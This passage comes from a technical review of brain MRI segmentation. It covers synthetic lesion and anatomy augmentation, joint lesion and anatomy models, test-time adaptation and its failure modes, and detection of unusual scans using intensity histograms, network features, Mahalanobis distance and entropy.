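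BrainAug also varies the anatomy. Ordinary random warps change neighbouring regions independently, although in a real brain the ventricle usually grows as the hippocampus shrinks. BrainAug links structures that lie close together and matching structures on the left and right, and samples volume changes that tend to agree across these links. It then expands or shrinks the cerebrospinal fluid to keep the total volume inside the skull about the same. The correlations between regional volumes in the generated brains closely followed those in real people (r = 0.85), while ordinary warps produced almost no agreement.

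This raised average Dice by 0.054 over the better of two ordinary methods in the main comparison, and by 0.016 to 0.027 with two other starting brains. Hossain and colleagues expect smaller gains when the training set already contains many different brains. Their test cohorts included healthy people and people with autism or neurodegenerative disease, but none was a stroke or tumour cohort. BrainAug's warps, like SynthSeg's, keep every structure beside the same neighbours.

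### SIAM and SuperSynth

*SIAM* describes a network of the same name that labels 16 structures across the whole head, including blood vessels, the skull and the dura mater (the tough membrane around the brain). Its developers trained it from only six label maps, but spent several weeks manually labelling each person. To vary the anatomy, their software thickens or thins the cortex and other structures in steps of 0.25 mm before it assigns random brightnesses.

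They compared SIAM with FastSurfer, SynthSeg, SuperSynth and GOUHFI, another network trained on synthetic images. The table gives Dice scores for grey matter in three of their test sets. It also shows how well each tool's grey matter labels agreed between T1-weighted and T2-weighted scans of the same person, and the average error in measuring a simulated loss of grey matter.

| Tool | Children with brain abnormalities | Adults at 9.4 tesla | Newborns | T1–T2 agreement | Error in measured loss |
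|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSurfer | 0.840 | 0.731 | 0.263 | not possible | 25% |
| SynthSeg | 0.840 | 0.804 | 0.824 | 0.917 | 68% |
| SuperSynth | 0.860 | 0.850 | 0.864 | 0.927 | 46% |
| GOUHFI | 0.842 | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.902 | 31% |
| SIAM | 0.859 | 0.916 | 0.912 | 0.952 | 24% |

FastSurfer, which was trained on real T1-weighted scans, fell far behind on newborns, whose tissues have a different contrast, and on scans from an unusually strong magnet. But on the 37 children with congenital or acquired brain abnormalities, all five tools scored within 0.02 of one another. Those scans had ordinary T1-weighted contrast, so the main difficulty was the anatomy, and training on synthetic contrast gave little or no advantage. The reference labels for this group vary in quality, which may hide some differences between the tools.

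Four of these children had severe hydrocephalus, in which fluid greatly enlarges the ventricles and presses the brain against the skull. Every tool partly failed to segment their grey matter. Only SIAM and SuperSynth labelled the deep structures about as well as in the other 33 children. SIAM's developers say that their network, like most current methods, has limited performance on diseases that strongly change the geometry of the brain.

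SynthSeg gave consistent labels across sequences, but the last column shows that it was much worse than FastSurfer at measuring grey matter loss. This is a concern for memory clinics, because a network that depends heavily on typical shapes can produce nearly the same segmentation for a thinned cortex as for a healthy one.

Claims that a tool works on every contrast also need checking. SuperSynth scored 0 for the skull on CT scans of nine people, although the skull is easy to see on CT. When the SIAM team ran this comparison, SuperSynth had no published description to explain the result.

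Adding a label during training can reduce segmentation errors. FreeSurfer, FastSurfer and GOUHFI often label the dura mater as grey matter, which looks similar on T1-weighted scans. SIAM makes this error less often because its training includes a separate label for the dura. A separate label could also help with lesions, but the dura lies in much the same place in everyone, while a stroke or tumour can have almost any shape and appear in many places.

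### Pasting strokes into healthy brains

A direct way to supply the missing label is to copy lesions from patients. *Synthetic Data for Robust Stroke Segmentation* (Chalcroft, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) combined tissue maps from 2,579 scans in OASIS-3, a study of ageing, with 419 stroke outlines from ATLAS. The software aligns the maps and outlines to a standard brain and pastes a stroke into a healthy map. It grows or shrinks the outline at random, blends its edge into the surrounding tissue and varies the brightness inside it, since strokes often have a partly damaged rim. It then assigns each tissue a random brightness, as SynthSeg does.

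The final network was trained on these images and on the 419 real T1-weighted scans that the outlines came from. A second network was trained on the real scans alone. The table gives each network's mean Dice score for the stroke lesion on ATLAS and its median score on each of the other collections.

| Test scans | Real training scans only | Real and synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, T1-weighted (same collection as training) | 0.575 | 0.482 |
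| ARC (old strokes), T1-weighted | 0.752 | 0.723 |
| ARC, T2-weighted | 0.004 | 0.268 |
| ARC, FLAIR | 0.120 | 0.141 |
| ISLES 2015 (more recent strokes), FLAIR | 0.000 | 0.212 |

As with BrainAug, training on synthetic data lowered accuracy on familiar scans but raised it on unfamiliar ones. Chalcroft and colleagues report that the drop on ATLAS was not statistically significant, but the confidence intervals barely overlap, so a hospital whose scans resemble ATLAS should allow for some loss of accuracy.

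The gains on unfamiliar sequences are large only relative to a network that found almost nothing, and a median of 0.268 is still poor for clinical use. Results were better when the researchers averaged the network's outputs over all available sequences of each ARC patient. The median was then 0.602 with synthetic training and 0.034 without it.

The network also labels grey matter, white matter and cerebrospinal fluid, but Chalcroft and colleagues scored only the stroke, so their results don't show whether the labels of healthy tissue beside a stroke became more accurate. A hospital measuring anatomy needs to know this. The evidence that artificial lesions improve anatomy labels comes mainly from SynthSeg's small white matter lesions.

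### Drawing lesions at random

Copying real lesion outlines limits training to diseases for which someone has drawn them. *Pathology Randomization for Synthetic Priors and Zero-Shot Detection* (Roberts, Hossain and colleagues, November 2026) describes PathoDraw, which generates artificial lesions instead. Unlike UNA, it uses no real stroke outlines or patient scans in training.

PathoDraw starts with one of 1,033 label maps from healthy young adults and selects a plausible place for a lesion. Some lesions follow the white matter around the ventricles, as in small vessel disease. Others fill part of one artery's territory, as strokes do, or form a single mass anywhere in the brain, like a tumour. A smooth random pattern determines the exact shape. The software then replaces the healthy labels there with labels for the lesion's core and rim. Sometimes it also pushes the surrounding anatomy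 outwards, as a growing mass would, which adds some of the displacement that healthy maps lack.

The lesion's brightness is a mixture:

$$\mu_{\text{lesion}} = (1-f)\,\mu_{\text{host}} + f\,\mu_{\text{mod}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{host}}$ is the mean brightness of the tissue that the lesion replaced, $\mu_{\text{mod}}$ is that of cerebrospinal fluid or grey matter, and $f$ is a random fraction. If $f$ is 0.5 and a white matter lesion is modified towards fluid, its mean is halfway between those of white matter and fluid. On a T1-weighted scan, where white matter might have a mean of 180 and fluid a mean of 30, the lesion's mean is 105, which is darker than the surrounding white matter. On a T2-weighted scan with means of 80 and 200, the lesion's mean is 140, which is brighter. Lesion contrast therefore changes realistically with acquisition contrast, which would not happen if lesion brightness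 were drawn independently at random.

The network has two outputs. One gives the healthy labels that would be there without the lesion, and the other shows where and by how much the scan's brightness departs from normal. Compared with a network trained only on healthy label maps, PathoDraw raised Dice for finding the lesion from 0.228 to 0.537 on T1-weighted scans of gliomas and from 0.184 to 0.369 on T1-weighted scans of strokes. Dice hardly changed for white matter lesions on FLAIR (0.255 and 0.259).

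These scores are upper limits because the researchers chose the detection threshold for each dataset using the test scans. The comparison network also used a different calculation to turn its output into a lesion map, so the artificial lesions may not account for the whole gain.

The evidence on anatomy is more limited. On 331 people without focal lesions, PathoDraw's anatomy labels agreed with those of the network trained without artificial lesions, so adding artificial lesions to the training does not seem to harm ordinary use. The main results do not include scores for the labels of healthy structures beside a stroke or tumour. Roberts and colleagues also train the network to predict healthy labels underneath the lesion. As with lesion filling, a hospital would have to remove those labels before measuring volumes.

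### Labelling anatomy and lesions together

A joint model labels healthy structures and lesions in the same scan, so that lesion voxels no longer have to take a healthy label. In the version of SAMSEG that Cerri and colleagues extended for multiple sclerosis, the probability of a lesion at voxel $i$, before the software considers brightness, is

$$P(\text{lesion at } i) = f_i \times \rho_i$$

where $\rho_i$ is how often lesions occur at that place in the brain and $f_i$ is how well a lesion there would fit the shapes that the model has learned.

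Cerri and colleagues constrain the estimated brightness of lesions by adding the equivalent of 500 imaginary lesion voxels, with the same mean brightness as white matter but 50 times its variance. The real voxels outweigh these in a patient with many lesions, but in a patient with few, the lesion class has a very wide bell curve that picks up anything unusual in the white matter.

Suppose that on a FLAIR scan white matter has a mean brightness of 100 and grey matter a mean of 120, both with a standard deviation of 10, and a plaque has a brightness of 180. The plaque is six standard deviations above the grey matter mean. At that brightness, the wide lesion curve, with a standard deviation of about 71, has a probability density nearly five million times that of the grey matter curve, which easily outweighs the rarity of lesions.

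The same method can fail on a T1-weighted scan. With the earlier means of 80 for grey matter and 110 for white matter, a plaque with an intensity of 75 fits the grey matter curve about seven times better than the wide lesion curve. In the researchers' tests, SAMSEG outlined lesions best when its input included FLAIR, while a T1-weighted scan visibly improved the anatomy labels, so they recommend using both.

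With both sequences, SAMSEG's average Dice score for lesions was between 0.54 and 0.65 in four groups of patients. In one group, seven experts had outlined the lesions. SAMSEG's average score against the individual experts was 0.57, while the experts' average scores against one another ranged from 0.59 to 0.69. SAMSEG found an average of 9.0 cm³ of lesions in people with multiple sclerosis and 1.0 cm³ in healthy volunteers, some of whom had small white matter changes.

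Cerri and colleagues had no reference labels for the healthy structures, so they compared SAMSEG's labels with those it produced when they masked out lesions that experts had outlined by hand. This comparison shows whether the automatic lesion model can replace a manual mask, but not whether the anatomy labels are right. SAMSEG also leaves lesions out of the white matter volume, so a clinic that wants to include them has to add them back.

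SAMSEG's lesion model covers only white matter lesions. jSTABL, a neural network from Dorent and colleagues (2021), covers both multiple sclerosis and gliomas. According to Himmetoglu and colleagues, it learns anatomy from volunteers' T1-weighted scans and lesions from patients' multi-sequence scans. Nobody has to label both in the same brain, which removes the main difficulty in training a joint model.

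The method assumes that a lesion does not change the anatomy labels a network predicts from the T1-weighted scan. Tumours violate this assumption, so Himmetoglu and colleagues added a step that adjusts the network to each patient, while still training on separate collections.

### Adapting the network to one patient

Their network has one branch for the T1-weighted scan, which labels anatomy, and another for the FLAIR scan, which finds the lesion. A final part combines the two, using learned weights that control how much each branch contributes at each place. For a new patient, the method works as follows:

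1. The FLAIR branch estimates a lesion mask.
2. The T1 branch labels the anatomy on the patient's original scan.
3. The software replaces the contents of the mask with random values, and the T1 branch labels the altered scan.
4. The software compares the two sets of anatomy labels and changes the weights of the T1 branch to make them more alike, with new random values each time.
5. The network produces the final labels for anatomy and lesion from the original scan, using the adjusted weights.

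Lesion filling is meant to give the network realistic tissue. Here the random content is deliberately unlike a brain, because the aim is to make the network ignore that region.

With $x_A$ for the healthy part of the scan, $x_L$ for the lesion part and $\tilde{x}_L$ for its random replacement, as before, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}_L}\!\left[\ell\big(a_\theta(x_A + x_L),\; a_\theta(x_A + \tilde{x}_L)\big)\right] + \ell\big(a_\theta(h),\; y_h\big)$$

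Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the T1 branch, $a_\theta$ for its anatomy output, $\ell$ for the soft Dice loss averaged over all structures, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over many random replacements. The first term is small when the contents of the lesion do not affect the anatomy labels. The second term uses a T1-weighted scan $h$ of a healthy volunteer and its correct labels $y_h$. Implementers should minimise this loss, as the paper's text says, although its printed algorithm says to maximise it.

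Himmetoglu and colleagues also include the adaptation in the original training, using a technique called meta-learning. This gives the network starting weights that suit the later adaptation.

### How labels become consistent but wrong

The first term needs no correct labels for the patient, which makes the adaptation possible but also risky. A network that labelled the whole brain as white matter would be perfectly consistent across the original and altered scans, even though its segmentation would be useless.

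Less obvious failures are possible too. Suppose a tumour has displaced the basal ganglia, which occupy 10,000 voxels. With one set of weights, the network labels 9,000 of these voxels correctly, but 500 of those labels change when the contents of the tumour change. With another set, it labels all 10,000 as white matter on both scans. The first term favours the weights that mislabel every voxel, although the other set is much better.

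The healthy scan helps keep the network from forgetting normal anatomy, because the second term would rise sharply if the adjusted network also failed to label the volunteer's basal ganglia. But it gives little protection against errors caused by displacement. The volunteer's basal ganglia are in their normal place, so a network could label them correctly, miss the patient's displaced ones on both versions of the scan, and still have a loss near zero.

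The method also depends on the lesion mask. If the mask misses the swelling around a tumour, the software never randomises that area, and the swelling can still affect the labels nearby. A mask that covers healthy tissue trains the network to ignore real anatomy. In the test on glioma patients, the full method's average for grey matter was barely higher than that of the network trained on lesion-free scans, so the method's benefit remains uncertain.

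Chalcroft and colleagues provide a clearer example of adaptation going wrong. They tested several methods that adjust a stroke network to new scans without correct labels. One of them, TENT, changes how the scan's brightness enters the network to make the network's predictions more confident. On FLAIR scans from ARC, this raised the median Dice score of the synthetically trained network from 0.141 to 0.361. On T1-weighted scans from the same collection, it lowered the score of the network trained on real scans from 0.752 to 0. Predictions can be fully confident and still wrong, just as they can be fully consistent and still wrong, so a network can meet TENT's objective by predicting with complete confidence that there is no stroke anywhere.

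Another method compares the network's output with a cleaned-up version from a second network that has learned what plausible labels look like. It raised the synthetically trained network's score on T2-weighted scans from 0.268 to 0.543, but slightly lowered the scores of both networks on T1-weighted scans. Adaptation helped most where the original segmentation was poor but not a complete failure.

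A hospital that uses such a method should keep the segmentation from before the adaptation and have someone review any large difference from the segmentation after it. It should also run its acceptance test with the adaptation switched on, because the method adjusts the network differently for every patient and testing the starting weights does not test the adjusted networks.

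## Detecting unusual scans from image intensities and network features

Better training prevents only some errors, so a hospital also needs a way to detect scans unlike those the network was trained on. Software can do this even if no one has specified in advance what makes a scan unusual. It turns each training scan into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and models the distribution of those vectors. Each new scan gets a score that rises with its distance from that distribution, and staff review any scan whose score exceeds a threshold.

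The whole-scan score does not show where the scan is unusual or whether the segmentation is wrong. The choice of features matters most, because no distance measure will detect a lesion that barely changes them.

### Measuring distance from the training scans

Ordinary distance treats all features alike. Mahalanobis distance allows for how much each feature varies among the training scans and for how the features vary together:

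$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

Here $z$ is the new scan's feature vector and $\mu$ is the average training vector. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ contains the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair of features. Some papers leave out the square root, which does not change how the scans rank.

Suppose the two features are the average brightness of the left and right halves of the brain, measured from the training mean. Each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, because a scan that is bright on one side is usually bright on the other. One new scan has the values (2, 2) and another has (2, −2). Both are 2.8 from the mean in ordinary distance. With unit variances and a correlation of $\rho$, the formula becomes

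$$D = \sqrt{\frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

This gives √(0.8 / 0.19), or about 2.1, for the first scan and √(15.2 / 0.19), or about 8.9, for the second. The second scores higher because it is bright on one side and dark on the other, which is very rare in the training set, while the first is just rather bright. If the features follow a bell curve, 95% of ordinary scans score below about 2.4, so a threshold there would accept the first scan and flag the second.

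The formula works well only if the training vectors form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. Scans from three scanners may form three clouds, with the average in an empty gap between them. Mahalanobis++ partly corrects this by rescaling every vector to length one before measuring the distance. *MahaVar* (2026) explains that this brings the features closer to the bell curve that the formula assumes. Another option is the ordinary distance to the nearest training scan, which works for a cloud of any shape. However, a single faulty training scan can then make similar faulty scans look normal.

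### Intensity Histogram Features

The simplest features come straight from the brightness of the voxels. Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, tested a method called Intensity Histogram Features (IHF), which needs no neural network. On MRI it works as follows:

1. The software resamples the scan to voxels of 1 × 1 × 1.5 mm.
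2. It clips the intensities at their 1st and 99th percentiles and rescales them to between 0 and 1.
3. It divides this range into equal bins, for instance 150, and calculates the share of voxels in each. These shares form the feature vector.
4. It applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the training vectors vary most. The software keeps enough directions to preserve 99.99% of the variance.
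5. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from the training average, or the ordinary distance to the nearest training scan.

PCA makes it possible to calculate the Mahalanobis distance reliably. The covariance matrix of the raw shares has no inverse because the shares always add up to one. A small training set causes the same problem. In *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images*, an earlier paper on the method, Frolova, Vasiliuk and colleagues (2022) could not use 200 bins with Mahalanobis distance on MRI because they had fewer than 200 training scans.

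### The 2023 benchmark

Vasiliuk and colleagues built their MRI benchmark on 239 contrast-enhanced brain scans of people with a vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour on the nerve for hearing and balance. They trained a U-Net on two thirds of the scans to outline the tumour and kept the rest as ordinary test scans.

The unusual scans came from 105 schwannoma patients in another collection, 262 patients with glioblastoma and 359 healthy people. They also included copies of the ordinary test scans damaged in four ways. A parallel CT benchmark started from chest scans with lung nodules.

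The main score is the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". Ordinary scans are the positive class here, so a false positive is a missed unusual scan rather than a false alarm. The researchers set each method's threshold to accept 95% of ordinary scans, then report the share of unusual scans it also accepts. Lower is better, and random guessing would score 0.95.

On MRI, the nearest-neighbour version of IHF averaged 0.08, while an ensemble, which measures how much several trained networks disagree, averaged 0.81. The table also includes a spectral method that uses the network's internal features. The Dice column shows how well the U-Net outlined tumours in each group. Its Dice score on ordinary scans was 0.92.

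| Unusual MRI scans | Dice | Accepted by IHF | Accepted by spectral method | Accepted by ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwannoma, other scanners | 0.89 | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Glioblastoma | 0.86 | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| Healthy, no contrast agent | 0.85 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Spikes in the scanner's raw data | 0.83 | 0% | 36% | 77% |
| Lower resolution in one direction | 0.87 | 9% | 20% | 77% |
| Simulated movement | 0.91 | 0% | 58% | 88% |
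| Noise, blur or altered contrast in one area | 0.57 | 47% | 33% | 75% |

IHF did much worse on CT, where it accepted 43% of unusual scans on average and 88% of those from different scanners. Frolova and colleagues had earlier concluded that histograms solved the problem, reporting an average AUROC of 0.996 on CT with Mahalanobis distance. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unusual scan scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The 2023 paper, which added the PCA step and changed some of the test sets, reports 0.84 for the same distance.

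### Relevance to networks trained on healthy brains

The benchmark's training scans contained tumours and its unusual scans included healthy brains, which is almost the reverse of the situation for a network trained on healthy subjects. The healthy people had received no contrast agent, and their scans came from other makes of scanner. Either difference could be enough to identify their scans from a histogram, even if the histogram contained no information about disease.

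The glioblastoma comparison is better controlled, because Vasiliuk and colleagues chose contrast-enhanced scans from the same model of scanner. IHF flagged all 262 scans. But the scans came from a different collection, and the researchers acknowledge that their groups may differ in ways they did not identify.

Scanner differences strongly affect a scan's intensity histogram. Frolova and colleagues trained a simple classifier on histograms from the 359 healthy people's scans, which fall into six groups by scanner make or protocol. It identified the correct group for 98.9% of the scans. At a new hospital, IHF could therefore flag nearly every patient, with or without a lesion. Refitting IHF on local scans would stop those alarms, but it could then no longer flag a scanner that was missing from the segmentation network's training data.

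A histogram also discards position, so shuffling all the voxels in a scan would leave it unchanged. Small lesions have little effect on it. The median stroke in the study by Schell and colleagues was 3.7 cm³, or 0.3% of a 1.2-litre brain, and an even smaller share of a scan that includes the head and the surrounding air. Ventricle volume varies by more than 3.7 cm³ among healthy people, so a small, fluid-filled stroke cavity may change the histogram no more than slightly large ventricles would.

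The benchmark gives this concern some support. Only the last kind of damage in the table affected just one area of the scan, as a lesion does. It lowered Dice by far the most, yet IHF accepted 47% of these scans. IHF rejected every scan with simulated movement, although movement barely affected the segmentation. The local damage is a crude substitute for a lesion, since Vasiliuk and colleagues say no real imaging process produces it.

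In a follow-up, *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) measured the average loss in Dice on the unusual scans that each method accepted. They left out the local damage. With no detector, the loss on MRI was only 0.05, so even a perfect detector could have prevented little. IHF reduced the loss to zero. A simple measure of the network's uncertainty did slightly better still, although its AUROC of 0.47 was no better than chance. It accepted many unusual scans that the network had segmented well, such as healthy brains in which the network correctly found no tumour.

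### Later tests of whole-image features

Researchers have since tried radiomic features, which are measurements of brightness, texture and shape calculated with fixed formulas. According to *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024), distances based on these features separated unusual medical images from ordinary ones better, on average, than those based on features from networks trained on photographs or medical images.

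*Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test much closer to the problem of healthy-trained networks. A hippocampus network trained only on healthy people had an average Dice of 0.90 on similar people, 0.79 on a dataset that included people with schizophrenia, and 0.55 on a dataset of older people, some with Alzheimer's disease.

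They then ranked 320 hippocampi from the two unfamiliar collections by their distance from the training set. For every threshold, they measured how much the average error (1 minus Dice) of the accepted cases exceeded the error under a perfect ranking. Within each collection, radiomic features of the whole image gave an average excess error of 0.040. Features from DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision network, gave 0.029. Including the predicted outline of the hippocampus lowered the DINOv3 figure to 0.022.

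The same step had a larger effect on prostate scans, where the value fell from 0.073 to 0.030. Joham and colleagues conclude that whole-image features mainly reflect how a hospital's scans look, which is a poor guide to whether a particular segmentation is correct. Their hippocampus test included shrinkage and other differences between groups of people, but no strokes or tumours.

### Features from inside the network

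According to Hong and colleagues, most detectors for segmentation networks use feature maps from the network's intermediate layers. A typical detector takes the maps from the deepest layer of a U-Net, shrinks them by averaging neighbouring values (pooling), and calculates the Mahalanobis distance of the result.

The spectral method in the 2023 benchmark, from Karimi and Gholipour, summarises a layer differently. It arranges the layer's feature maps as the rows of a matrix, with one column for each position in the scan. It then calculates the matrix's singular values $s$, which measure how strongly the maps share a series of independent patterns, and rescales their logarithms to length one:

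$$\phi = \frac{\log s}{\lVert \log s \rVert}$$

A scan's score is the Euclidean distance from its $\phi$ to the nearest training scan's $\phi$. Like a histogram, the singular values do not change if the positions are shuffled. But each value in a feature map depends on the surrounding tissue, so the method can respond to texture and shape as well as brightness.

In the 2023 benchmark, the spectral method was better than IHF at rejecting CT scans that showed the liver instead of the chest. It accepted 13% of them, while IHF accepted 51%. The spectral method also did better on local damage to MRI scans, but worse on movement and on spikes in the raw data.

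Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-layer Aggregation as a key to feature-based OOD detection*, examined whether using more layers helps. They trained networks to outline tumours on T1-weighted scans from BraTS and tested several detectors on 7,796 MRI and CT scans with 20 kinds of change. The best detector was FRODO. It averages each feature map to a single number, calculates a separate Mahalanobis distance $D_\ell$ for each of the $L$ layers, and takes the mean:

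$$D_{\text{multi}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} D_\ell$$

The table gives AUROC for selected tests. The network's Dice was 0.83 on ordinary scans. For the other groups, Dice is available only where the scans had tumour outlines.

| Test scans | Dice | Pooled features, one layer | Spectral, one layer | Spectral, all layers | FRODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma, another centre | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
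| Healthy brains | – | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Strokes | – | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| White matter lesions | – | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| After epilepsy surgery | – | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Added noise | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FLAIR instead of T1-weighted | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Using all the layers greatly improved the detection of unfamiliar diseases. On this task, the pooled features of a single layer did worse than guessing. Their AUROC was 0.12, which means that a healthy brain looked more ordinary than a tumour scan in 88% of comparisons. Tumours vary so much in position and size that the average training scan may resemble a brain without one.

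In the first row, unlike the others, a good detector should score about 0.5, because the network did as well on scans from the other centre as on ordinary ones. FRODO scored about that, which suggests that its high scores for strokes and surgery are not merely due to a change of hospital. The spectral method with all layers scored 0.84, so it would cause many needless alarms at a new site. FRODO has a similar problem with noise, which it detected perfectly although Dice fell by only 0.02.

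FRODO's performance also depends on the segmentation network's design. Its overall AUROC was 0.95 with one network and 0.86 with another. Lambert and colleagues attribute the difference to feature collapse, in which a network gives unusual images nearly the same features as ordinary ones.

These networks were trained on scans with tumours, so their scores cannot predict how well FRODO would detect a stroke with a network trained on healthy brains. The two benchmarks do not show whether FRODO or a histogram method is better, because Lambert and colleagues did not test a histogram method and Vasiliuk and colleagues did not test FRODO.

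### Too many features and too few scans

Mahalanobis distance becomes unreliable when a detector uses far more features than it has training scans. Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation*, give an extreme example from liver MRI. The deepest layer of their network produced 98,304 features per scan, and they had 337 training scans. Those scans can vary in at most 336 directions. They show no variation in the other nearly 98,000, so any difference in a new scan along those directions produces an enormous distance.

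The inverse covariance matrix took 72 minutes to calculate and 75.5 GB to store. The training scans had an average distance of about 1,200. The new scans averaged about 1.5 billion, whether the network had segmented them well or badly.

Reducing each scan to two numbers with PCA raised AUROC from 0.51 to 0.90. Of 23 scans with artefacts such as movement, 18 fell more than one standard deviation from the training average, while 12 of the 13 well-segmented test scans fell within that distance. But only about 39% of a two-dimensional normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of its average, so a hospital that wanted to accept 95% of ordinary scans would need a wider boundary, which could miss more of the scans with artefacts.

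The extended study, *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Woodland, Patel and colleagues, 2024), covered four liver networks and added nearest-neighbour distance, which needs no covariance matrix. On the unreduced features, nearest-neighbour distance beat Mahalanobis distance with every network. For the first network, the AUROCs were 0.87 and 0.48, but after reduction the difference nearly disappeared (0.94 and 0.93). The best results for that network used the distance to the 256th nearest of the 337 training scans, so the score measured how far a scan was from most of the training set.

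Here a scan counted as unusual if its Dice fell below a cutoff, usually 0.95, so these AUROCs show how well distance finds poor segmentations. The comparison with confidence-based scores changed from one test to the next:

| Test scans | Best Mahalanobis | Best nearest neighbour | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 liver MRI scans | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 352 liver MRI scans from another hospital | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
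| 248 abdominal CT scans | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The figures in the second row are uncertain because only seven of the 352 scans fell below its lower cutoff of 0.80. All the distance scores are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the test results to choose the best settings.

One patient in the smallest test had a large tumour and was missing parts of the liver. This patient's six scans scored clearly higher than most others on both distances, although their Dice scores varied widely. The detectors correctly identified unusual anatomy, but the distances could not be used to tell which of the six segmentations had failed.

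### How averaging hides a small lesion

FRODO and many other detectors average each feature map over the whole scan. Suppose a feature has a value of 1 in healthy tissue and 5 inside a lesion. A 3.7 cm³ stroke fills 0.3% of the brain, so it raises the average only from 1 to 1.012. If the average varies between healthy people with a standard deviation of 0.05, the stroke shifts it by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is too little to detect reliably with any threshold. A 60 cm³ tumour would raise the average to 1.2, a shift of four standard deviations.

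*Toward Training-Free Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection in 3D Medical Images* (Le Gia, 2026) compares small blocks of tissue instead of using a single average. The method describes each block with a general-purpose vision network and searches for similar blocks in other people's scans. Healthy tissue usually has close matches in several other brains, while a lesion usually has none. Even blocks 14 mm deep can dilute the signal from a small lesion, so a second pass uses thinner ones. In tests on brain metastases, gliomas and strokes, the benefit of thinner blocks depended strongly on the type of scan and the lesion contrast. Le Gia also warns that the method may miss an abnormality that many of the scans share in the same place. This could matter in a multiple sclerosis clinic, where many patients have plaques beside the ventricles.

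Small lesions were also a problem for Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*. Their network outlined lung tumours on CT, and the unusual scans showed other diseases or other parts of the body. They calculated features only around the predicted tumour, which reduces dilution by the rest of the scan. The detector they recommend for general use still missed 54% to 69% of the scans with other chest diseases when the predicted tumour was no larger than 4.3 cm³.

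### No single layer or score suits every shift

The best layer for detecting an unusual scan depends on what makes the scan unusual. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) measured the Mahalanobis distance after every step of networks that classify chest X-rays. In one network, pacemakers were easiest to detect after step 51 (AUROC 0.75), and when the training set contained only men, women's scans were easiest to detect after step 44 (AUROC 0.72). At the last hidden layer, which many earlier studies had used, the scores were only 0.57 and 0.56.

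Averaging over layers avoids having to choose one. *TrustMix* (2026), a general machine-learning paper, also reports that in deeper networks averaging gives a better signal than the last layer alone. But averaging can hide a change that affects only one layer. If 20 layers each usually give a distance of 5 and a lesion raises one of them to 15, the mean rises only to 5.5.

Anthony and Kamnitsas instead divided the network into four parts, each with its own detector, and flagged an image if any of the four exceeded its threshold. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of ordinary and unusual images classified correctly, rose from 68% with the best weighted average to 71%. They tuned the thresholds on the same two kinds of unusual image, so 71% is the most the method could achieve in that test. Using several detectors also produces more false alarms. If four independent detectors each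 accept 95% of ordinary scans, only 81% of ordinary scans pass all four.

Mahalanobis distance is also worse at detecting diseases in the part of the body the network was trained on. In the lung study by Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, its AUROC was 0.99 for scans of kidney cancer or the healthy pancreas, but 0.87 for scans of blood clots in the lung and 0.71 for scans of patients with COVID-19. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary scans, the detector accepted 96% of the COVID-19 scans. A brain lesion is this harder kind of change, because most of the scan still resembles the training scans.

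Detection improved when the detector was trained on examples of ordinary and unusual scans. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the same network features, and got good results with as few as 20 scans of each kind. Its AUROC was 0.96 for blood clots and 0.95 for COVID-19, even though its training included no scans from people with COVID-19. A hospital could try the same approach with 20 local scans that show strokes or tumours. It would need to choose different regions for the features, because a network trained on healthy brains does not predict a lesion outline to centre them on.

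Any such detector needs a test that separates the effects of lesions from those of scanner differences. The hospital can compare the detector's scores on lesion-free scans from a familiar scanner, lesion-free scans from a new scanner, and scans of patients with lesions from the familiar scanner. If the scores rise for the new scanner but not for the patients with lesions, the detector can detect a change of scanner, but the hospital needs another method to find lesions. None of these benchmarks included that comparison for a network trained to label healthy anatomy.

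## Using uncertainty and models of normal anatomy to find lesions

A map of the unusual voxels would show a reviewer where to look, which a single score for the whole scan does not, and it could also provide the mask that lesion filling needs. Software can make such a map by measuring how uncertain the segmentation network is at each voxel, or by using a second model to predict how the brain would look without disease and marking where the scan differs from that prediction.

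### Entropy of the softmax probabilities

The simplest measure of uncertainty is the entropy of a network's softmax probabilities:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of label $k$. Entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. With three labels and natural logarithms, the maximum is log 3, or about 1.10. The voxel from the first section, with probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, has an entropy of 0.52.

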